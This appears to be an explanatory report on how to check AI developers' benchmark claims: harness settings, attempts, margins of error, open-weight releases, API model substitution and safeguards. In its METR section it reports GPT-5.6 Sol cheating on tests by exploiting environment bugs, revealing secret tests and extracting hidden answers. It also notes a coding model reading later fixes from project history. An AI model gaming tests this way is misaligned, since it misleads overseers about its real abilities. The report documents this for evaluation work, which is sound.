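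Scores can also stop being comparable when the same tester changes its methods over time. In February 2026 Epoch upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and models' scores rose significantly. Comparing a January score with a March one would therefore have overstated progress in AI. Epoch's default chart now leaves out the older results.

The harness also determines whether the model can look up the answers. The coding model IQuest-Coder beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench, but according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, its test environment held each project's full history, and the model read the later fixes there. Epoch deletes all history from after each bug report and blocks internet access, and a tester who does the same should say so in the claim.

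Naming the harness lets other people repeat the test. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, checked its set-up for the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro by running GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that this reproduced OpenAI's figures.

### One model, 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number that people needed. The nonprofit ARC Prize, which built the test, had always used the same plain harness for every company's models.

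In July 2026 OpenAI's researchers investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the plain harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes on them, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest parts.

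OpenAI kept the reasoning from one move to the next and used "compaction", which summarises a long record instead of cutting it off. With these changes, Sol's score on the public games went from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

When Astra launched, ARC Prize tested it both ways on the Semi-Private set, games that it doesn't publish. Its "Provider Adapter" harness includes the two features OpenAI had recommended. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score for each level of reasoning effort:

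| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter at no reasoning effort than without it at maximum effort. The best adapter run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

Both headline numbers are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under identical conditions, and the adapter to measure how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. A customer choosing a product may care more about the adapter score, since OpenAI uses the same features in ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI says the settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, although it recommended them after studying Sol's failures on that test.

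The comparison in OpenAI's launch table is harder to defend. It showed a gap of 92 points by putting Astra's 99.9%, from the adapter, beside Sol's 7.8%, from the Standard harness, and mentioned Astra's harness only in a footnote. TNW, a technology site, repeated the comparison in its launch coverage, as it admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the Standard harness the gap is 55 points. With OpenAI's settings it may be about 60, if Sol's 38.3% on the public games is a fair guide to the unpublished ones. Astra is far better than Sol in all of these comparisons, but OpenAI's table overstated the improvement by more than 30 points.

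Comparisons between companies are just as sensitive to the harness. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the Standard harness, but TNW reports that it cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

### Attempts and budget

SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reported that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. Sol's figures were 55.9% and 68.7%. An announcement that gave only "99.2%" for Astra and "55.9%" for Sol would be accurate but misleading, because it would compare Astra's result within four attempts with Sol's result in one.

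If Sol had an independent 55.9% chance of solving any task on each attempt, it would solve about 96% of tasks within four tries. It solved 68.7%, so its failures must be concentrated on tasks it tends to fail every time. Retrying therefore helps a customer much less than you would expect from the single-attempt score.

Developers can also run a whole test several times and publish the best result. A note under OpenAI's table says that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". If luck alone gives repeated scores a standard deviation of two points, the best of six runs will be about 2.5 points above the model's true average. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that companies can rerun tests under different conditions very quickly, and that doing so is "better for their marketing".

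A token limit can lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to skill. Epoch found that the larger version of gpt-oss needs more than 32,000 tokens to take GPQA-Diamond properly, and some hosting companies cut it off before then. Epoch's limit on SWE-bench Verified is two million tokens per task, not counting repeated reading of stored text, and models rarely reach it. A reader who knows this limit and how rarely models reach it can rule it out as an explanation for a low score.

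### The scoring rule

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, summarises a model's ability as a "50% time horizon". This is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Length here means the time the task takes skilled people, not the time the model spends on it. METR estimates the horizon by giving the model over 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

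When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more than any public model METR had evaluated on the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

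METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on what it did with those attempts:

- If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the estimate is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR throws the cheating attempts away, it is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Several of the most informative long tasks then have no data left.
- If cheating counts as success, it is over 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

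The choice also changes Sol's rank. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models. Its usual rule suits an employer who wants the work done as instructed, but it may understate Sol's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. A company that advertised "270 hours" without the rule would be making a claim that METR declined to endorse.

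Even without cheating, an AI-written fix that passes the tests may not be acceptable to a project's maintainers. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review AI-written fixes, and they would have rejected many that passed the automatic tests. "Fixes 70% of bugs" should therefore read "passes the tests for 70% of bugs".

### The margin of error

Suppose a model solves 20 of 40 tasks. If the tasks are a random sample of the work that the claim is about, the standard error of the score is

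√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 0.079,

where p is the share solved and n is the number of tasks. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the score is 50% give or take about 15 points. The model's true success rate could plausibly be 35% or 65%. With 400 tasks, the margin would be about 5 points.

Comparisons between models are even less certain than single scores. If one model scores 50% and another 65%, each on its own sample of 40 tasks, the margin of error on the 15-point difference is about 21 points, so the second model may not be better. Giving both models the same tasks and comparing them task by task usually narrows the margin. A perfect score also has a margin of error, although the usual formula wrongly gives zero. A model that solves 40 out of 40 tasks could still have a failure rate of up to about 7%.

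Checking a reported rate requires the number of test items. On 3 September, OpenAI's page listed Astra's rate of hallucination, meaning false statements presented as fact, as 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again. Reuel and Hardy complained that the system card, OpenAI's technical report on the model, omits the number of items in the test. With 200 items, the margin of error on 4.2% would be nearly 3 points, and luck could account for much of the change, whereas with 10,000 items the margin would be 0.4 points, and something other than luck must have changed.

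The formula accounts only for chance in which tasks are in the test. OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by "a few percentage points" with the checkpoint, harness and run. That is reasonable for many tests, but on ARC-AGI-3 changing the harness changed Astra's score by 37 points. A margin of error is meaningful only alongside a description of the set-up it applies to.

### Human help

For many years, the best result on small gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that bound to 240. At Astra's launch, OpenAI announced that the model had "helped establish" a bound of 186. That phrase could describe a model that found the central idea or one that checked a mathematician's algebra. The published proof doesn't show which of these the model did.

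Human help directly changes a model's score on a test with many tasks. If a model finishes 50 of 100 tasks alone and 20 more after an engineer corrects one wrong step in each, the developer could report 50% or 70%, but only 50% is the unaided score.

Written guidance is a milder form of help. For one coding test, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message telling it to follow each project's conventions and avoid unnecessary test files. OpenAI said it hadn't tuned the message to the test and printed it in a footnote, so a rival can rerun the test with and without it.

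### Rewriting an announcement

OpenAI opened its launch post by calling Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Nobody can refute this claim, because it doesn't specify a task. If "most intelligent" meant the highest score on the general Intelligence Index published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the claim would be false by OpenAI's own table, where Astra scores 61.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.7.

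The sentence "Astra also saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" is more promising. A checkable version could read:

On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's scores on the Semi-Private set of ARC-AGI-3, which measures how efficiently a player learns unfamiliar puzzle games compared with people. With a harness that keeps the model's reasoning between moves and summarises long records, Astra scored 99.9% at high effort, at a cost of $18,817. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort, at a cost of $26,098, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Each Astra score is the best of six effort settings.

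To make the claim fully checkable, OpenAI would add the exact checkpoint, the number of runs behind each score and how much the scores varied between runs. Even without these details, a rival with API access could test this version of the claim on the public games, using the code ARC Prize has released. The scores wouldn't match exactly, since Sol scored higher on the public games than on the unpublished ones. But if Astra scored only 40% on the public games with the same harness and settings, the rival would have good reason to doubt the claim.

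## Releasing the model's weights

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and claimed results comparable to those of OpenAI's o1. Anyone could download R1 and test this claim. Eleven days later, in *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) accepted that R1 was "a very good model", though they thought it worse than o1 in many cases. They rejected the popular belief that V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, had cost only about $6 million. Outsiders could use the weights to judge R1's ability within days, but not to settle how much V3 had cost.

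### What a download lets a rival do

A rival that has the weights can rerun every published test on its own machines, then change the harness, the number of attempts or the tasks. The maker never sees the new tasks, so it can't train a later model on them.

The files also show the model's size and design. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a preview of V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, or weights. V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its weights, about 49 billion, for each token. Each of its 61 layers has 384 specialised blocks and sends each token to six of them. A rival can check all these numbers in the files.

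A rival can measure running costs too. DeepSeek claims that V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, when reading a million tokens. Anyone with both models can check this. Other companies can also host the model and sell access to it, and their prices help to show whether the maker's price is realistic. Patel and colleagues suspected in 2025 that DeepSeek was selling access at cost to gain market share. But third-party hosts have sometimes charged less than DeepSeek for its models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*. That is some evidence against a large subsidy, although the hosts may also lose money or run a compressed version of the model.

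Fine-tuning, or training the model further, helps testers check claims about what a model can't do. If a tester asks for help with a cyberattack through an API and the model refuses, the tester doesn't know whether it has the skill. A tester with the weights can train away the refusals and ask again. If the model still fails, that is better evidence that it lacks the skill, though not proof.

Private testing of the largest models takes expensive hardware. V4-Pro stores most of its weights in half a byte each, but they alone still take up roughly 800 gigabytes of memory. Even DeepSeek tested two rival open models, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, through their makers' APIs, and left some of their scores blank because the APIs were overloaded.

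### A claim that failed after release

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, chief executive of the startup OthersideAI, released Reflection 70B on Hugging Face and called it "the world's top open-source model". He said he had made it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 on artificial data from a company called Glaive.

VentureBeat (2024) reported that outsiders could not reproduce Shumer's scores for Reflection over the following days, and that Artificial Analysis got significantly lower ones. Shumer blamed the upload to Hugging Face and promised corrected files. Yuchen Jin, whose company had tried to host Reflection for the public, said a private API for the model performed much better than the download. Some users also found signs that the model's answers came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

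The mismatch delayed the verdict because low scores from the download might have come from a poor model or a faulty upload, and high scores from the API might have come from a good model or from somebody else's model. Nearly a month passed before Sahil Chaudhary, Glaive's founder, published a post-mortem with weights, training data and test code. According to a later VentureBeat (2024) article, he had found a bug in the original test code. The corrected score fell from 79.7% to 70.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 99.2% to 95.2% on the school-level GSM8K. Two other scores also fell and two rose slightly. The Decoder (2024) quotes Shumer's admission that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported".

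Chaudhary denied that the API had ever used Claude, but one sceptic pointed out that a month was long enough to train a new model that would support his account. Outsiders had no way to tell whether the files released in October held the model that had produced the scores reported in September.

### How to check a release

A tester should first make sure that everyone has the same files. Hugging Face displays a hash for each large file, and the tester can compute the hash of the downloaded copy to compare. Changing a single weight would change the hash. A match rules out a corrupted download but not a corrupted upload, which was Shumer's excuse. To rule that out, the developer has to publish the hashes of the files it tested alongside the scores. If Shumer had done so, outsiders could have seen on the first day whether he had uploaded the right files, and in October whether Chaudhary's were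 different.

The next step is to reproduce the developer's set-up, because an honest claim can look false under the wrong settings. V4's smaller version, V4-Flash, scored 88.1% on GPQA-Diamond at maximum reasoning effort and 71.2% with reasoning turned off. To reproduce the higher score, a tester has to allow a context window of 384,000 tokens and start the prompt with an instruction that DeepSeek published. The coding scores are harder to reproduce exactly, because they come from DeepSeek's internal harness. But DeepSeek specifies the harness's two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files, and its limits of 500 steps and 512,000 tokens of context, so a tester can build a similar harness.

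Some difference between runs is normal. If a model solves about 80% of 500 tasks, two runs will rarely differ by more than 5 points through luck alone. A larger gap means the set-ups differ or the claim is wrong.

The last step is to use questions that people wrote after the release, which can't have been in the training data. DeepSeek rated V4-Pro at 3,206 on the programming contest site Codeforces, using 114 problems from contests held between May and November 2025. It released the model in April 2026, so some of those problems or their solutions could have been in the training data. A rival can run the released weights, without internet access, on problems from contests held since then. Those problems may be harder, so the tester should run other models on them too and see whether V4-Pro keeps its rank.

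### How makers' scores held up in 2026

Independent testers have mostly confirmed that the leading open-weight models of 2026 are strong, but the makers' own comparisons tend to flatter them.

| Model | Maker's result | Independent result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April) | 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, level with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 out of 100 on one software project, against 97 for Claude Opus 4.7 |
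| Kimi K3 (July) | Behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, across 35 tests | 57 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for Sol |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 (October) | 77.0 on the coding test DeepSWE, against 74.0 for Claude Opus 5 and 73.0 for Sol | 45 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 |

The independent result for V4-Pro comes from International Business Times Australia's *Can DeepSeek Compete With OpenAI, Google and Anthropic?* (2026), which adds that V4-Pro reached 89 only with a third-party tool. Analysts in the article also warned that DeepSeek had compared V4-Pro with older versions of rival models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

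The claims for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, held up best. Moonshot used three different harnesses across its tests, so its comparisons weren't like for like, but The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* judged that Artificial Analysis had largely confirmed them. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that an independent British test later found K3's cyber skills far behind those of the leading models. It also reports a similar gap in mathematics. A model can therefore be near the frontier on the tests its maker picked and on a broad independent index, but far behind on a skill that matters to a government.

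Independent results also need careful reading. Artificial Analysis reported that K3's hallucination rate on a test of factual knowledge was 51%, up from 39% for its predecessor. That rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, and K3 answered 46% of all questions correctly, compared with 33% for its predecessor. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose only from about 26% to 28%.

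The two results for V4.1-Flash-1017 don't contradict each other. Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance* gives DeepSeek's score on one coding test, while the index combines many kinds of task and includes Opus 5.5, which is newer than the Claude model DeepSeek chose for comparison. A customer who read only DeepSeek's figures might still expect a better all-round model than Artificial Analysis found. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, Franzen (2026) similarly judged that early outside evidence on the September version pointed more to good value for money than to a clear lead in ability. The claim to be cheap has held up better. Tom's Hardware reports that in Artificial Analysis's tests, only one model in the same class cost less per task, the open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro from the phone maker Xiaomi.

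### Training cost

A model's weights do not show what its training cost. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, nearly all of them for the main training run, and assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. It stated that the figure covered only the official training of V3 and left out earlier research and experiments.

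Much of the public discussion dropped that qualification. Patel and colleagues compared the figure to presenting one item on a bill of materials as the price of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history and had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, and that V3's training run would have occupied about 4% of those chips. These estimates are also hard to check, because Patel and colleagues refer readers to their firm's own model of the chip industry for the details. The estimates don't measure the cost of V3 either, since they include chips that DeepSeek shared with its parent, a hedge fund that used some of them for trading.

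Outsiders can at least check whether DeepSeek's chip-hours are plausible. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active weight per token. V3 has 37 billion active weights, and DeepSeek reports 14.8 trillion training tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Spread over the 2.664 million chip-hours of the main run, that total is about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, around a sixth of the H800's peak at the low precision DeepSeek used. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used more general formulas and predicted a similar figure, about 2.5 million chip-hours. But only the 37 billion active parameters can be checked from the weights. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as many tokens, the cost would have roughly doubled, but the files would have been the same size.

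Later evidence has mostly favoured DeepSeek. Patel and colleagues noticed that the original R1 paper didn't mention computing power, and inferred that the true figure would have shown that DeepSeek had more chips than people thought. DeepSeek has since added figures to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reporting that it used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a forerunner, and about 80 hours to train R1, plus 5,000 chip-hours to prepare data. That comes to about 147,000 chip-hours, or $295,000 at V3's rental price, on top of the cost of V3. The total leaves out preparatory experiments with a smaller model on older chips. Because DeepSeek reported these numbers itself, they weaken the critics' inference but don't disprove it.

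The $5.6 million was probably accurate for what DeepSeek said it covered, but it seems badly misleading as the price of building V3 from scratch. Excluded costs can add up quickly. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a test of four learning rates (settings for how much a model changes at each training step) for one late stage of training. Each ran on 256 chips for 36 hours, so choosing this one setting took about 37,000 chip-hours.

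Developers also count different things, which makes their figures hard to compare. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists the $5.576 million for V3 beside $0.53 million for MiniMax-M1, another Chinese model, but the second figure covers only one stage of training, while the first covers a nearly complete run. The two figures therefore can't be used to rank the companies by efficiency.

DeepSeek disclosed less about V4. Its description of the training set-up gives the number of tokens and many technical settings but no chip count, hours or cost. By the same rough formula, V4-Pro, with 33 trillion tokens and 49 billion active weights, would have needed about three times as much computation as V3. The type of chip is also unclear, which matters because the US restricts exports of Nvidia's best chips to China. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had trained V4 on chips from the Chinese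 company Huawei. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, relaying Reuters, reports a narrower claim from Huawei, that its chips did part of V4-Flash's training, and notes that DeepSeek didn't say whether it had also used Nvidia's. Outsiders can't find out by running the model, because weights trained on either company's chips will run on the other's.

### Data, dates and stronger models

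DeepSeek released R1 without its training data, so *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) doesn't count it as truly open source. Without the data, outsiders can't rule out contamination or tell how much a developer relied on distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. Patel and colleagues thought some of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI's models. The Decoder suggested that K3's weakness in cyber skills and mathematics could be a sign of distillation, but it could equally mean that Moonshot focused on other skills.

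A release date shows only that a developer had the ability by then, and the developer may already have a better model, as Meta does with Muse Wonder. DeepSeek's releases show how quickly published weights can fall behind a company's ability. DeepSeek released V4-Flash's weights in April 2026. An updated version, which it opened to API users on 31 July, scored 50 on Artificial Analysis's index, 10 points more than April's version and 6 more than the much larger V4-Pro, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash正式版跑分亮相* (2026). Artificial Analysis's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (max)* listed the update as proprietary. A rival who judged DeepSeek by April's weights, even with perfect testing, would have underestimated it by at least 10 points.

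DeepSeek estimated in April that V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by three to six months. This admission is easier to believe than a boast, and outsiders can test it by running V4-Pro beside older closed models. But the estimate only describes the model DeepSeek published. A rival who wants to know how far behind the company itself is would need evidence about the models it has not released.

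## Letting outsiders test the model through an API

A developer can keep its weights private and still let outsiders ask the model their own questions through an API. If the system solves a hard problem whose solution nobody has published, something behind the API can solve such problems. Outside testing has often confirmed developers' claims, as when Epoch AI checked their GPQA scores.

A tester using an API sees only the responses it returns. A different model may be answering, or the provider may have changed the model since the last test. The provider may also run the right model badly, and safeguards may block answers the model could have given.

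### Which model is answering

Asking a model its name doesn't reliably identify it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, gave models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba a hidden instruction saying they were Meta's LLaMA, and their answers generally matched it.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a better check for models whose weights are public. The tester runs the published weights on a trusted machine and compares their output with the API's:

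1. Choose 25 prompts. Theirs were 100-character fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, with an instruction to continue the paragraph.
2. Collect 250 continuations of up to 50 tokens from the trusted copy, about ten per prompt, and 250 from the API at the same randomness setting.
3. Take pairs of continuations of the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token.
4. Average this count for pairs from the trusted copy (A), pairs from the API (B), and mixed pairs with one from each (C). Then calculate A + B − 2C.
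5. Draw two fresh sets from the trusted copy, do the same calculation, and repeat this 1,000 times to see how large the result gets by luck. If the API's result is larger than 95% of these, conclude that the API's output differs.

Suppose two continuations from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, two from the API match at 14, and mixed pairs match at 9. The result is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. If the API were running the same model in the same way, the three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to zero.

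In simulations, Gao and colleagues detected models they had compressed or watermarked at a median rate of 77.4%. They then tested 31 endpoints (one company's service for one model) at nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven endpoints, including all of Perplexity's, differed from Meta's weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. In one example, three continuations from Perplexity all gave the same publisher and year for a book, while those from the trusted copy of the model varied.

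A failed test does not prove fraud, because a company may have compressed the weights to save money or changed a setting by mistake. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and states that the companies did not see the results before publication.

A dishonest provider can send only some requests to a cheaper model. Cai and colleagues found that when a fifth of the answers came from a compressed version of the model, the test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest one.

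In *API-TAIL* (2026), the company TokenRhythm Technologies describes a method for catching this. The tester uses the published weights to calculate how improbable each API answer is. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the answers together, so the method corrects for the shift and then counts the answers that remain very improbable. When 10% of answers came from another model, 200 requests detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of the 26 honest endpoints. TokenRhythm's versions of two older tests, including Gao's, detected nothing under the same conditions. The new method also failed completely in one set-up, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model. These are the company's own results, so they need independent confirmation.

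All these checks need a trusted copy to compare with, which nobody outside OpenAI has for GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can still compare a reseller with the developer's official API. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Real Money, Fake Models*, testing eight models at each of three unofficial resellers. They sent a standard set of questions and matched the answers to a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints looked like a different model from the one on sale. On six endpoints whose true model they knew, the method wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time. At that rate they should expect fewer than one false alarm in 24, so error alone is unlikely to explain eleven mismatches, although resellers' settings may make false alarms more common.

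An ordinary benchmark can fail to reveal that an API provider has substituted one model for another. The model one reseller sold as GPT-4o-mini appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. On GPQA-Diamond, the real GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6% and Qwen scored 42.9%. The difference was clear only on a harder mathematics test, where they scored 14.4% and 3.3%.

If the developer runs the API itself, no test of a closed model's output can fully establish which model answered. That may not matter to a rival who only wants to know what the developer can do, but it matters to a customer who wants to know whether the published scores describe the product.

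### Models that change behind the same name

With each token, some APIs return the probabilities the model gave to the most likely alternatives. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used these to watch for changes. Every hour they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints at ten companies and asked for one token back. The probabilities vary slightly even when nobody has changed anything, partly because the same chips are processing other users' requests. So they compared the average of 24 readings with the average of the next 24, and counted only jumps far outside an endpoint's usual variation.

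Over more than four months, researchers monitoring model APIs found 37 likely changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Checking one endpoint hourly for a year would cost about 14 cents at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned the token probabilities the check requires. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a method that needs only the output tokens and searches for prompts whose answers shift noticeably after even a tiny change to the model.

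Chauvin and colleagues can't tell what changed in these cases. Their method picks up new chips and software as well as new weights, and it can detect a single step of further training. Many of the 37 changes may therefore have made no difference to the models' abilities. They asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, and none would give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. So a customer who gets a worse score in March than in January can't expect the provider to explain why.

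### Providers that run the same model differently

The Decoder reports that when Epoch AI ran the open-weight model GLM-4.6 on GPQA-Diamond through different companies, the model scored around 80% at Together and through Fireworks' own API, but below 40% at Mancer and AtlasCloud. A tester who chose Mancer might have concluded that the maker's claims were false.

Much of the gap had little to do with the model's knowledge. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. Some companies rejected requests that came too fast, and some returned empty or unfinished answers. Fireworks did well when Epoch used its API directly but had both problems through OpenRouter. Epoch also found that companies served new models worse than established ones, so tests in the first days after a launch are the least reliable.

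Artificial Analysis (2026) now measures these differences regularly. It runs the official weights on its own machines, following the maker's instructions, to get a reference score, and reports each company's score as a percentage of that. In August the most restrictive endpoints for GLM-5.2 got half its reference score or less on a set of very hard academic questions, because they cut the model off before it had finished reasoning. Most endpoints for DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the reference, and DeepSeek's own endpoint scored slightly above it.

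A low score through another company's API is weak evidence against a developer's claim unless the tester has ruled out hosting faults. A high score is much better evidence for the claim, since bad hosting seldom raises a model's score.

### Safeguards that hide ability

GPT-6 Astra's public version finds and repairs security flaws in code, but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a working demonstration of an attack. A small group of testers gets fuller access first, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI advertised a score of 39.0% for Astra on a test of exploiting software flaws, but an ordinary customer trying to reproduce it would probably get refusals. Tests of a public version can therefore show a model's minimum level of ability, but not its maximum.

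The gap between what a model will do and what it can do may be very large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the public GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of advanced cybersecurity requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and available only to approved users, completed 95.0%. Yet with the access OpenAI gives approved defenders, Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard step limit on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a full attack. Anyone who judged Sol's abilities by the 1.5% would have badly underestimated them.

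Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 causes a further problem because another model can answer a request that Fable's safeguards block. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying at launch that more than 95% of sessions ran without a switch to another model, and that in those sessions Fable performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which the public could not use. Benchmarks can trigger the safeguards more often. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 4.8 had replaced Fable on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.

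Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and the safeguards block eight. Fable solves 69 of the other 92, and Opus solves four of the blocked ones. The tester could then report any of these scores:

- 69%, if blocked tasks count as failures
- 73%, if Opus's answers count
- 75%, if the tester leaves out the blocked tasks (69 / 92)

The 73% is the score a customer who allowed the switch would get. Without safeguards, Fable would have scored between 69% and 77%, depending on how many of the eight blocked tasks it could solve. The 75% is a reasonable guess at that score only if the blocked tasks were about as hard as the rest.

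The safeguards can also change while the model's name stays the same. The coding-tool company Kilo tested Fable at its launch on 9 June 2026 and retested it on 4 July because Anthropic had retrained the software that decides which requests to block. By August, Anthropic was sending blocked biology requests to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. A score that includes the substitute's answers could therefore have changed between June and August even if Fable had not.

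### Who gets to test

| Access | Who can check | Who is shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Anyone in a country the provider serves | Testers who need many answers, because providers limit free use |
| Paid | Anyone there who can also afford the test | People in excluded countries or without the money |
| Invitation-only | People and organisations the developer approves | Everyone else, probably including most rivals |

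Even paid access leaves out some of the people with most reason to check the model. Zhang and colleagues note that people in China, Russia and Iran can't use OpenAI's API directly, and that Anthropic forbids sales in regions it doesn't support. Some researchers use unofficial resellers instead, and Zhang and colleagues found 17 such services in 187 academic papers. Some published results may therefore come from a different model than the one the paper names.

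Rival developers may also be unable to use the public API to check how good Claude is at AI research, because Anthropic blocks some requests about building frontier language models or about copying Claude by training on its outputs. It charges for many of the blocked requests.

Contracts can restrict what testers publish. The database company Oracle has long barred customers from publishing benchmark results without its permission. If an AI company did the same, its customers could still check its claims for themselves, but their results would not help anyone else.

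Invited testers can check abilities that the public version refuses to use, but the developer chooses the testers. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6-Cyber quotes Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps, who says that in under a day the model finished work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. His account is better evidence than OpenAI's word alone, but OpenAI chose which customers to quote.

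### How to run the test

A tester should use the developer's own API where possible and request a dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, because an undated name may point to a newer model next month. If the weights are public, the tester can check whether the API matches them by running the same questions on a trusted copy.

Evaluators should log the time, requested version, settings, full answer, token count and reason the answer ended for every call. Artificial Analysis found that the lowest-scoring endpoints for two models produced roughly half as many tokens as its own copies of the models, so short answers in the log are a sign of bad hosting. Evaluators who ran Fable in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, also had to check the log for switches to Opus, since the answers didn't mention them.

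Spreading the calls over several days makes it less likely that a short period of poor performance decides the score. A drop from one day to the next within the margin of error is not good evidence that the model has changed.

The questions should be unpublished, partly to avoid contamination. Cai and colleagues also warn that a provider could recognise benchmark questions and send them to the real model while serving everyone else a cheaper one. Repeated prompts could reveal the tester, and the provider could keep any question it receives. It is therefore safer to repeat only a small set of questions to look for changes, and to measure ability with questions that are each used once.

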